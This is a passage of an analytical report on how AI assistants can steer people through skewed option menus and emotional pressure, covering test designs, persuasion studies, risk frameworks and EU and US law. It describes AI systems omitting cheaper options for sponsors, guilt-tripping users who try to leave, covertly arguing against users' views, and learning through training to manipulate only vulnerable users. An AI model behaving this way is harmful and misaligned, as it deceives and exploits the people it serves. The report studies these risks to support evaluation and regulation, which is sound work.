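The evaluators can make that comparison by repeating the same request while changing who the sponsor is. Suppose an assistant can choose from ten flights but shows the user three. Two of the ten, from airlines X and Y, have similar prices and times. The evaluators send the request 400 times. In half of the runs, the company's instructions name X as the sponsor, and in the other half they name Y. Within each half, X comes before Y in the search results half of the time. The evaluators then count how often X is among the three flights shown. These figures are invented:

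| Share of replies that include X | X before Y in results | Y before X in results |
|---|---|---|
| X is the sponsor | 90% | 74% |
| Y is the sponsor | 62% | 46% |

On average, X appears in 82% of replies when it is the sponsor and 54% when Y is, a difference of 28 percentage points. X appears in 76% of replies when it comes before Y in the results and 60% when it comes after, a difference of 16 points. Each comparison is between two sets of 200 runs, which gives a margin of error of about 9 points, so neither difference is likely to be due to chance.

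Evaluators can run the test without deciding what the ideal menu would be. If X leaves at a more convenient hour, the assistant has a good reason to show it more often. But X has that advantage whoever the sponsor is, so subtracting one rate from the other removes it and leaves the effect of the sponsorship. Evaluators could use the same method to check which flight the assistant recommends, whether it leaves out the price, and which flight the user can book without leaving the chat.

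The 28-point difference is between runs with opposite pushes. To separate the effect of promoting X from the effect of dropping it in favour of Y, the evaluators would need another set of runs with no sponsor. They would also need to allow some randomness in the replies or vary the route and date, because with DarkBench's settings of one reply and no randomness, repeating a request would mostly produce the same menu.

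Existing studies use parts of this design. Wu and colleagues assigned sponsors at random, but in their basic test the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the other. That test shows whether a model will let a user overpay, but it could miss a milder bias between equally good flights. Cherep and colleagues varied the order of products, but they studied what sways an agent that shops for someone, not what the agent shows its user.

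Swapping sponsors can't test for biases that involve no sponsor, such as a preference for famous brands. The evaluators could instead swap the airlines' names and keep the prices and times the same, although a reputation for cancelling flights would be a fair reason for a model to treat an airline differently. Outside testers can write their own instructions for a model, but they usually need the company's cooperation to change the instructions in a finished product.

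The swap test shows how a model changes the menu but not how people respond to it. A company could measure their responses by showing the resulting menus to customers. The model's part of the test needs no participants, so a developer could repeat it for every release.

### A test of tone over many conversations

Testing the emotional channel properly would take longer, because attachment takes time to develop. Researchers could randomly assign people to a plain or an affectionate version of an assistant and have them talk to it three times a week for a month. At set points, both versions would give advice with the same facts, the same options in the same order and the same recommendation, differing only in emotional wording.

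In the first and last weeks, the assistant could recommend a savings plan that pays the participant a pound less than the alternative, with both payouts visible. If affection raised the share who accept by 3 percentage points in the first week and by 12 in the last, the extra 9 points would suggest that the relationship had made people easier to steer, beyond any effect of warm wording alone. As with the interaction in a 2 × 2 design, detecting those extra points would take many participants.

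Keeping the advice fixed while varying the tone is the hard part, because people probably tell a warm assistant more about themselves, and an ordinary model would use that information. The researchers would therefore have to write the advice in advance and let the model change only its tone. Someone unaware of the study's purpose could then list the factual claims in both versions to check that the affectionate one has no extra arguments.

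People might also drop out of the plain version sooner, leaving only the keenest by the fourth week. To avoid comparing them with a more typical group, the researchers would need to offer the final choice to everyone who started, including those who had stopped talking to the assistant.

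## How the threats differ

The storage company can hide its "cancel" button without writing a single persuasive sentence. A fraudster who messages the same customer can't touch that button but can frighten the customer into handing over a password. Analysts compare such dangers with a threat model, an account of who might do harm, what they would need and whom they could reach. The answers tend to differ between the two channels:

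| Question | Choice architecture | Emotional manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it? | Whoever controls the product, and to some extent sellers whose listings it reads | Anyone who can get the target into a conversation |
| What access does it need? | The model's instructions, its sources or the buttons on the screen | A way to send messages, and preferably some knowledge of the person |
| Whom does it reach? | Everyone who chooses through the product or lets an agent choose | Anyone, but lonely, frightened or attached people have more to lose |
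| How fast does it work? | At the moment of choice | In seconds for alarm or curiosity, over weeks or months for attachment |
| Does the victim notice? | Rarely, if an option is missing | Often, but some tactics cause little resentment |
| Can someone undo it? | A corrected menu fixes later choices, and a refund may fix earlier ones | Deleting the plea doesn't remove the attachment |

Harm that would be easy to repair may still last if the person never notices it. A traveller who never learns that the assistant left out a €120 flight, for example, has no reason to ask for a refund.

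### What each actor would need

A company that sells placement already controls its assistant's instructions, so it can start influencing every user by adding one line in favour of an airline. But in the Princeton bookshop experiments, placement alone had little effect, and few people could identify an unlabelled promotion. The company therefore has a reason to sell favourable descriptions too. Each customer probably loses little, perhaps the difference between two fares, and the company can remove the line the same day if someone complains.

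A companion-app operator controls both the conversation and the screen around it, so it can have a character plead with users and hide the button for deleting an account. The app may have fewer users than a general assistant, but many of them come back daily and have told the character what they fear and want. An operator seeking engagement would probably choose teasers, because guilt made readers in the farewell study want to quit and teasers didn't. The harm is hard to undo because users would still be attached after the manipulative replies stopped, and closing the service would take away a companion that some of them rely on.

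A fraudster usually can't control the victim's options and has to rely on fear, affection and false information. AI makes this easier to do at scale, because a model can keep up thousands of fake romances at a time and a person only a few, but the fraudster needs a model that will cooperate. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, tests whether models will attempt harmful persuasion. Leading models almost always refuse a direct request for help with a crime, but in 2025 many readily agreed to persuade someone else to commit one. GPT and Claude models have since improved, while Gemini models have got worse. The test measures whether a model will try, not whether anyone is persuaded, and its harmful topics include terrorist recruitment, which is quite different from bank fraud.

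Fraud probably does the most damage per victim, who may lose their savings in a transfer that no bank can recover. A fraudster could also use choice architecture by setting up a fake shop for AI agents to find and adding a false label about customer satisfaction, which costs nothing. Agents in the supermarket experiments nearly always followed a label of this kind.

A political campaign can rarely change the options a voter chooses from, since election law fixes what appears on the ballot. It has to persuade with reasons and feelings, and models are good at this in conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people, in which leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least.

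*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates receiving a message from accepting it. Chatbots have more trouble getting voters to receive a message than television advertisements do, because an advertisement reaches people who didn't ask for it, whereas a chatbot needs someone to start typing and keep going. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is still no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies, even though every campaign and intelligence agency has access to it. That absence is some evidence that it isn't working, although successful covert persuasion would be hard to detect.

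Some of a campaign's effects look reversible. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with AI models about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in it, but later corrections reversed the increase. Misled participants' mock social media posts also changed little, so the false belief might not spread far.

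*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI reduced people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days, while attempts to strengthen those views failed. A campaign might therefore gain more by unsettling opposing voters than by encouraging its own supporters. This does not establish whether unsettled voters would switch sides or stay at home.

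### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The company that runs a chatbot doesn't have to win an audience, because people already talk to its product every day. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how far such a company could get by steering them quietly. They built an assistant with the usual features, including web search and voice, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks to get comfortable with it. The team then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three conditions:

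- **Ordinary:** The assistant stayed as it was for another eight weeks.
- **Covert:** For eight weeks, hidden instructions told the assistant to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.
- **Open:** The assistant stayed as it was, and participants then had one plainly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.

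Covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. In an imaginary vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, these would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, though the 1-point shift could be due to chance.

One reason for the difference is that the assistant seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered the topic. The team then added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to everyone's home screen, and by the end the share had risen to 60%. The team estimates that reaching 60% without these additions would have taken 11 more weeks.

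The additions to the home screen menu were choice architecture. They made no argument for or against basic income, but they seem to have changed what people talked about, which gave the assistant more chances to argue. Everyone got the new home screen, so the only evidence is a before-and-after comparison. Still, an operator that controls the menu can apparently use it to steer people into conversations where the other channels can influence them.

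The covert message also had little effect on the people who received it. Adjusting for participants who never received it doubles the estimate to 0.068, which is still about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings went on to have over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views changed no more. Weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect building up. Sentences mentioning basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one, so the covert version contained much less argument.

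The tenfold gap partly reflects timing, because the survey measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards. In a side experiment in which the assistant praised social media, the effect faded from 0.168 to 0.101 after three weeks. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would still be about six times the covert one.

Participants in the covert group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They used it as much as everyone else did but were a little less willing to continue using it after the study. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to argue more openly to have a large effect, which would make it easier to catch.

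This is good evidence against one kind of slow influence, in which an assistant slips political arguments into conversations about something else. It is much weaker evidence about flight searches and AI companions. Someone who asks for a flight to Lisbon gives the assistant an opening every time, and a skewed list has its full effect immediately. A companion doesn't have to wait for an opening either, because the conversation is often about the relationship. The covert instruction was also deliberately restrained, and a company could train a model to persuade, not only instruct it to. The participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material.

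### Steering that nobody planned

A model can also learn to steer people without anyone instructing it to. When a company trains a model on user feedback, users or a stand-in for them score its replies, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. The score might record a thumbs-up, a booking or another hour of conversation. None of these measures whether the reply served the user well, so training reinforces any tactic that raises the score, whichever channel it uses.

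Training may produce flattery in the emotional channel, as with OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update. In choice architecture, it could produce a shorter menu. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a travel assistant earns a point for each booking. If it shows three flights, 60 users in 100 book one, but if it shows only one, 70 do, because fewer of them stop to compare. Training will push the assistant towards showing one flight, although nobody at the company decided to hide the others.

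User feedback offers some protection against emotional pressure, since a person who finds a plea creepy can give it a thumbs-down. It offers almost none when an assistant leaves a flight off a list of options, because users can't object to an omission they don't know about. Feedback may therefore remove the clumsiest emotional tactics without correcting biased lists.

Even the protection against emotional pressure can fail if the model learns to tell users apart, as it did in the experiments by Williams and Carroll when only 2% of users were vulnerable. A small calculation shows why so few can matter. Suppose a manipulative reply gains one point from a vulnerable user and loses one from anyone else, compared with an honest reply. If the model uses it on everyone, the average change in score per user is

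0.02 × 1 − 0.98 × 1 = −0.96

If the model manipulates only the vulnerable users, the average change is +0.02. Training therefore heavily penalises indiscriminate manipulation but slightly rewards targeted manipulation. A company that checks a random sample of conversations would mostly see normal behaviour.

The experiment by Velez and colleagues provides newer, indirect evidence. The team took 437 opening messages from covert conversations and had the assistant answer each one again under the openly persuasive instructions. A reward model, which predicts the replies users would prefer and can supply the score in training, rated the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher. Training on such scores would favour covert steering over open argument. But the model was instructed to persuade in both cases. The comparison doesn't include replies that steer nobody, so it can't show that training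 would create steering where there was none.

It is harder to say who is responsible when nobody intended to manipulate. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the EU's ban on manipulative techniques applies even without that intent.

### Many small shifts or fewer large ones

A menu that has little effect on each person can still change more decisions than strong emotional pressure does. These figures are invented:

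| | Skewed menu | Emotional pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions it reaches | 10,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Share it shifts | 2% | 20% |
| Decisions it changes | 200,000 | 100,000 |

The menu changes twice as many decisions, but the pressure is ten times as likely to change a decision it is applied to. Repeated use concentrates the harm further. If 50,000 companion users make ten of these decisions each, the average user makes two that they wouldn't otherwise have made. If five million travellers book two flights each, about one in 25 takes a flight they wouldn't otherwise have taken.

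The ranking also depends on how much each changed decision costs. If the menu costs people €20 each time, the total loss is €4 million. Emotional pressure does more financial damage if the average loss exceeds €40, and a few months of an unwanted subscription could easily cost that much. A menu can also change more than 2% of decisions. The mild dark pattern in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment raised sign-ups by about 14 percentage points, which would be 1.4 million decisions here.

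Small shifts are much harder to prove than large ones. If half of people would make the choice anyway, a researcher needs about 9,800 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point shift at the usual 5% significance level, but only about 90 per group for a 20-point shift. The company running the menu has millions of records and could detect either shift, while an outside researcher might well find only the larger shift from emotional pressure.

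### What the risk frameworks would catch

AI companies publish frameworks listing the dangers they test for before releasing a model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a threshold for harmful manipulation, which Google still calls exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if its interactions with people can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" to a degree that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

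This fits a fraudster or a campaign using an unusually persuasive chatbot, whether the chatbot works through emotion or information. It fits choice architecture badly, because a default can change what people do without changing what they believe, and few people would consider a flight to Lisbon a high-stakes choice. Google also classes manipulation as misuse, meaning that a "threat actor" uses a model to cause harm. It's doubtful whether that covers a company that tells its own assistant to favour a sponsor, and it clearly leaves out a model that learned to flatter without anyone directing it to. A separate part of the framework covers models with aims of their own, but it is mainly about models undermining human control.

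The threshold also leaves out process harm. Google DeepMind explained in its Gemini 3 Pro report that the framework focuses on outcome harm because it is about what models can do. In April 2026, Google added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. Chemical and biological weapons and misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) have such a tier, but manipulation doesn't. Large numbers of small losses would fit in that tier, if they fit anywhere in the framework, and Google says it may extend the tier to other risks.

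Google argues against very costly security for models that reach the manipulation threshold, partly because the harm would develop more slowly than in other areas. The results from Velez and colleagues support this for political opinions. The argument is weaker for menus, because changing one instruction can affect every user the same day.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate risk category in April 2025, although recent models had reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) doesn't include persuasion in its three tracked categories or in those marked for further research. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company will handle persuasion through its Model Spec (the document that sets out how its models should behave), limits on political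 campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected strongly to dropping persuasion, which the old framework covered and other companies' frameworks mostly lacked. Some now cover it, including Google's and xAI's. xAI reported testing for harmful manipulation in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's approach. A capability threshold suits dangers that appear only when models become good enough at something, but any model can leave a flight off a list. Rules about behaviour could in principle catch guilt trips and hidden sponsorship in weak and strong models alike. But limits on political campaigning don't cover companions or shopping, and without a tracked category OpenAI has no set level of persuasive ability at which the framework would require stronger safeguards.

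OpenAI's position may change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework because of concerns about hacking. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement when explaining how the company had classified its newest model.

The EU's definition is the broadest of the three. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks they must consider, and defines it as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Distorting behaviour is enough to meet this definition, so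 a menu that adapts to each user could qualify. The chapter also highlights influence that people can't reasonably detect, which describes leaving a flight off a list better than it describes an emotional plea.

It is also the only one of the three definitions that clearly allows for unplanned steering, since it includes a model's own tendency to manipulate among the possible sources of risk. Those sources also include the number of users and the model's access to tools, so a developer would have grounds to examine an agent that makes small changes to millions of choices.

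Another condition, that a risk be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, could exclude much of this. A developer could argue that skewing a list of flights takes no advanced capability. The chapter also applies to developers of models rather than to the products that others build with them. Developers should take foreseeable uses into account, but the maker of a small companion app that runs on another company's model has no duties under the chapter.

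## Laws and safeguards for each channel

Most rules on choice architecture come from consumer law, while most rules on emotional manipulation come from newer laws about AI and children. The maker of a small companion app may have no duties under the EU's safety code, but it must still obey consumer law and the bans in the AI Act, which apply to finished products.

### Rules on menus and buttons

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or seriously impair their ability to decide freely. Its examples include making one choice more prominent, asking again after the user has decided, and making a service harder to leave than to join. The last example fits the photo-storage company's four cancellation steps, but the article probably doesn't apply to them. Under the Act, a platform is a service, such as a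 social network or marketplace, that publishes material from its users. A private photo storage service doesn't do this, nor does a chatbot that answers one person. The article also excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers, including much of what companies do to sell things.

The main EU consumer law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It covers misleading omissions and undue pressure, and an annex lists practices that are always unfair. One is showing search results without disclosing that a seller paid for a higher place. Another is telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk unless they buy. The directive therefore applies to both channels, but its ban on claims about the trader's job or livelihood is too narrow to cover a chatbot that says it will be lonely.

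In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices and on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. That act requires companies that sell subscriptions online to disclose the terms, get the customer's express consent and offer a simple way to stop the charges. In its largest case of this kind, the FTC accused Amazon of enrolling people in Prime without their consent and making them go through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to cancel. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing.

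The settlement also requires a clear button for declining Prime, and that button can no longer read "No, I don't want Free Shipping". A case about subscription menus therefore also removed wording that made refusal feel like a loss. In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the FTC's broader "click to cancel" rule because the agency had skipped a required analysis of the rule's effects.

Investigators can screenshot a fixed cancellation page and show it to a judge. They would have more trouble with an assistant that builds a new list for every traveller, unless the company keeps records of what the assistant left out.

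### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a replacement for the 2005 directive. According to the explanatory memorandum of its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the old law predates the attention economy, personalisation and digital subscriptions. The proposal would turn the directive into a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add new rules on digital practices.

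The EU's Digital Fairness Act is not yet law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the member states still have to take positions, and that the rules would apply only 12 months after the act enters into force. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover. Article 10 of the act contains a general ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces. The ban is much like Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but would cover every trader with an online interface.

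An annex would ban ten designs outright. Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese article based on press accounts of a leaked draft, lists all ten. They can be sorted roughly by channel:

- **Choice architecture:** making it harder to cancel than to sign up, ticking paid extras in advance, repeatedly asking people to reverse a decision, and using confusing double negatives.
- **Information:** hiding prices or renewal terms, falsely suggesting that there is no choice, making false or unqualified claims about stock or popularity, and faking a notification that someone has been in touch.
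- **Emotion:** presenting refusal as the wrong choice, and stressing scarcity again and again during checkout.

The storage company's four steps would be illegal if signing up took only one. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Digital Fairness Act* that online subscriptions would need a termination button and that free trials could not become paid plans unless the customer actively accepted. None of the ten items clearly covers an assistant that leaves out the €120 flight to Lisbon, so a regulator would have to use the general ban or the older rules on misleading omissions. It may also be disputed whether an assistant's choice of flights counts as interface design.

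The proposal does more about farewells than the list suggests. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", so consumer law could apply even when nobody buys anything. An AI companion that keeps pleading after the user says goodbye might then be repeatedly asking the user to reverse a decision. A single plea probably wouldn't count as a repeated request.

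Article 17 would also require an off switch for features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, including AI that simulates a relationship to keep people talking. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that users would have to turn these features off themselves. The Commission considered having them off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models. In its consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action preferred to opt in. The evidence on defaults supports the objection, since many users will probably keep whatever setting the company chose.

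The American technology think tank ITIF (2026) objects to the whole category of "addictive design". It argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, and that if "compulsive" or "excessive" use makes a feature addictive, books and television might count as addictive too. This is a fair criticism of the word "addictive", but it is less convincing as an argument against an off switch, because someone may want to leave a conversation without interference whether or not they have a disorder.

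### Rules on emotion

The AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines on the Act's prohibitions, published in February 2025, limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythm. An employer can therefore analyse the wording of staff emails without breaching it. A companion chatbot that infers from a user's messages that he is lonely also falls outside the ban, because it reads text and is used outside work and education. The ban does not cover provoking emotions, which a company can do without measuring anyone's feelings.

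The proposed EU KIDS Act, published on 17 September 2026, directly addresses emotional attachment. As Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, companions and general chatbots open to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, they also couldn't reuse what a minor had told them in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. The exception matters because a chatbot that has no record of a child's suicidal thoughts from the day before could miss the danger.

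Roeingh describes an AI companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed the child and promises always to be there. Each message looks harmless, and the child's dependence may appear only after months. Developers would therefore have to predict before release when comfort will turn into reliance, which is hard with today's short tests. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) describes this proposal and the Digital Fairness Act as the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

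California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was an early American law on companion chatbots. It requires operators to:

- tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
- have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts;
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human;
- take steps to prevent sexually explicit material for those minors.

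People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. But an operator could do everything on this list and still have its chatbot tell an adult that leaving would break its heart. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a chatbot, but legislators dropped that provision. The law also excludes bots used only for customer service, so it wouldn't cover the storage company's sad assistant.

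New York's companion law requires similar reminders for users of all ages. Regulators have also imposed penalties under data protection law, such as Italy's €5 million fine against Replika, which Mills (2026) mentions in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*. That case concerned matters such as age checks rather than emotional pressure.

### Applying the AI Act's manipulation ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, in force since February 2025, is the EU's most direct ban on manipulation by AI. It has three main elements. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

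An assistant uses choice architecture when it omits a €120 flight because the airline pays no commission, so the cheapest flight the traveller sees costs €180. A companion chatbot that answers a goodbye with "Please don't go, I'll be all alone" is using emotional manipulation instead.

| Element | Skewed list of flights | Guilt-laden farewell |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Deceptive if the assistant calls these the best flights available; less clear if it just lists them | Arguably manipulative, though the user can see it |
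| Distortion of behaviour | Likely, if the cheaper flight was otherwise as good | Doubtful for a short delay; stronger if the user keeps paying for the app |
| Significant harm | Very unlikely from a €60 loss | Unlikely from one goodbye; possible after months of dependence |

The original draft of the EU's AI Act addressed manipulation only by banning subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable people. *The EU’s AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods* criticised the focus on subliminal techniques, citing a meta-analysis in which subliminal stimuli had little effect. It discussed choice architecture as a more realistic means of influence and called for the Act to cover non-subliminal techniques. The final text covers them but doesn't name choice architecture.

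Adding the name would probably have changed little, since the same critics accepted that only some ways of arranging options might deserve a ban. They also wanted the Act to count harm to people's time and autonomy. The final text lists neither, and that omission matters more here. In the farewell experiment, a reply suggesting that the chatbot would feel neglected kept people about 26 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye. That delay isn't significant harm to health or finances, even if the reply shows some disrespect for the person's decision to leave.

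The Act's preamble says that the ban can cover techniques people notice but can't control or resist. This is closer to Klenk's view that manipulation can be open than to Susser and colleagues' view that it must be hidden. An open plea could therefore fall under the ban, but a regulator would still have to show that it appreciably impaired the user's ability to make an informed decision. That is hard to show when the plea works through guilt, because the user may have all the relevant facts and still feel unable to leave.

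Significant harm is the hardest element to prove in both cases. The guidelines list several factors: severity, cumulative effects, scale, how vulnerable the affected people are, and whether the harm is lasting or reversible. Since the article covers harm to groups, a regulator could try adding up the losses of a million travellers. But the preamble describes significant harm as a sufficiently important effect on health or financial interests, and it is unclear whether many losses of €60 would qualify. The case against the companion is stronger if months of pleas lead someone to spend their savings or stop seeing friends.

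Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but applies to any technique. An AI companion that makes a 14-year-old feel guilty for leaving could fall under it, as could a menu that steers people in serious debt towards ruinous loans. Lonely adults are less protected because, under the guidelines, loneliness isn't a specific social or economic situation, since anyone can experience it. Exploiting it may still breach Article 5(1)(a).

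The Digital Fairness Act would only partly close this gap. Its test of vulnerability includes personal circumstances, but only those grave enough to impair judgement, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. However, its general ban does not require significant harm. Consumer law therefore suits an ordinary skewed menu better than the AI Act does, and probably most farewells too.

### Safeguards for menus

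A company can separate recommendation from promotion by choosing and describing the options with a system that has no information about who has paid, and by showing ads in their own box. OpenAI says it keeps ads in ChatGPT separate from the answers and that the ads don't influence the answers. The Princeton bookshop experiments offer some evidence that separation would help. People chose sponsored books less than half as often when the chatbot was instructed to ignore sponsorship as when it was instructed to promote those books.

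Separation doesn't help if commercial deals determine which sellers the assistant can search. Auditors would need a record of which options the assistant found, which ones it dropped and which sources it never searched. They would also need swap tests that change the sponsor but keep the request the same. *The EU’s AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods* proposes "sludge audits" that look for mechanisms of this kind. Audits are useful mainly because they can detect steering that customers can't. Wu and colleagues could measure steering towards sponsors because they controlled both the sponsors and the instructions.

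Users can also ask for a neutral table of every flight the assistant found, showing each one's total price including baggage, stopover lengths and any commission. This should counter some of the steering in Wu and colleagues' tests, where models often left out the price of the sponsored flight. It would also give each rival the same space, whereas the bookshop chatbot sometimes dismissed rivals in a flat line or two. But the table will still be skewed if the search was, and the assistant may not be neutral even when asked. Telling GPT-5.1 to consider only the customer's interests made it recommend the sponsored flight more often.

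People seem willing to make such requests. In the user study from *Ads that Talk Back*, many participants asked the chatbot itself for control over the ads, for example by telling it to remove a mention of Nike. A company could make the comparison table the default so that users don't have to ask for it.

### Safeguards against emotional pressure

The simplest safeguard is for the chatbot to say goodbye when the user does, without adding a question, a teaser or a claim that it feels hurt. The farewell experiment tested something very similar, and people left much sooner after a neutral reply than after a teaser. The rule needs one exception, for users in despair, because their "goodbye" may be a warning of suicide and just letting them go would be dangerous.

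The evidence for session limits is weaker. Heavy use was linked to loneliness in the four-week ChatGPT trial, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so we can't conclude that a limit would help. The three-hour reminders in California and New York come too late to prevent a manipulative farewell, since the teaser worked just as well after five minutes as after fifteen. Character.AI went further in November 2025, when it ended open-ended chats for under-18s after first limiting them to two hours a day. A gradual reduction seems safer, because a sudden cut-off may distress someone who relies on a companion.

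Developers can also train models not to apply emotional pressure, but the evidence that this works is mixed. Williams and Carroll's team added safety training and used other models to filter out manipulative replies during training. These measures helped in some simulated settings and backfired in others, sometimes by teaching the model subtler manipulation. Kirk and colleagues showed that developers can make a model less relationship-seeking by adjusting its internal activity, though they did not test this as a defence against guilt-tripping.

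A developer who rewards a model for longer conversations but penalises guilt trips still rewards it for keeping people talking in other ways. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, trace manipulative design to business models that depend on engagement. If they are right, changing what the model is rewarded for should do more to reduce manipulation than penalising particular phrases.

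### Why disclosure fits neither channel well

Disclosure is the usual remedy for missing information, and legislators like it because it is cheap and easy to check. Karpas reports that most of the hundreds of chatbot bills introduced in US states focus on transparency or on reminding people that they are talking to a machine. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology objects that nearly all users already know this and respond socially anyway. People who feel guilty about leaving an AI companion usually don't hold a false belief that the reminder could correct.

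On a menu of flights, a label can identify a sponsored flight but can't show that a cheaper one is missing. Labels may not help much even when the sponsored option is visible, and they did not clearly reduce sponsored choices in the bookshop experiments. In the user study from *Ads that Talk Back*, only 51.7% of participants noticed the disclosure, and two clicked on it. One participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise.

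That study also found some benefit from disclosure. With GPT-4o, people who got no disclosure viewed the advertised products about 19% more positively than people in any other condition. A label may therefore make some people more sceptical of what they see, which is a reason to keep labels alongside audits and separate advertising.
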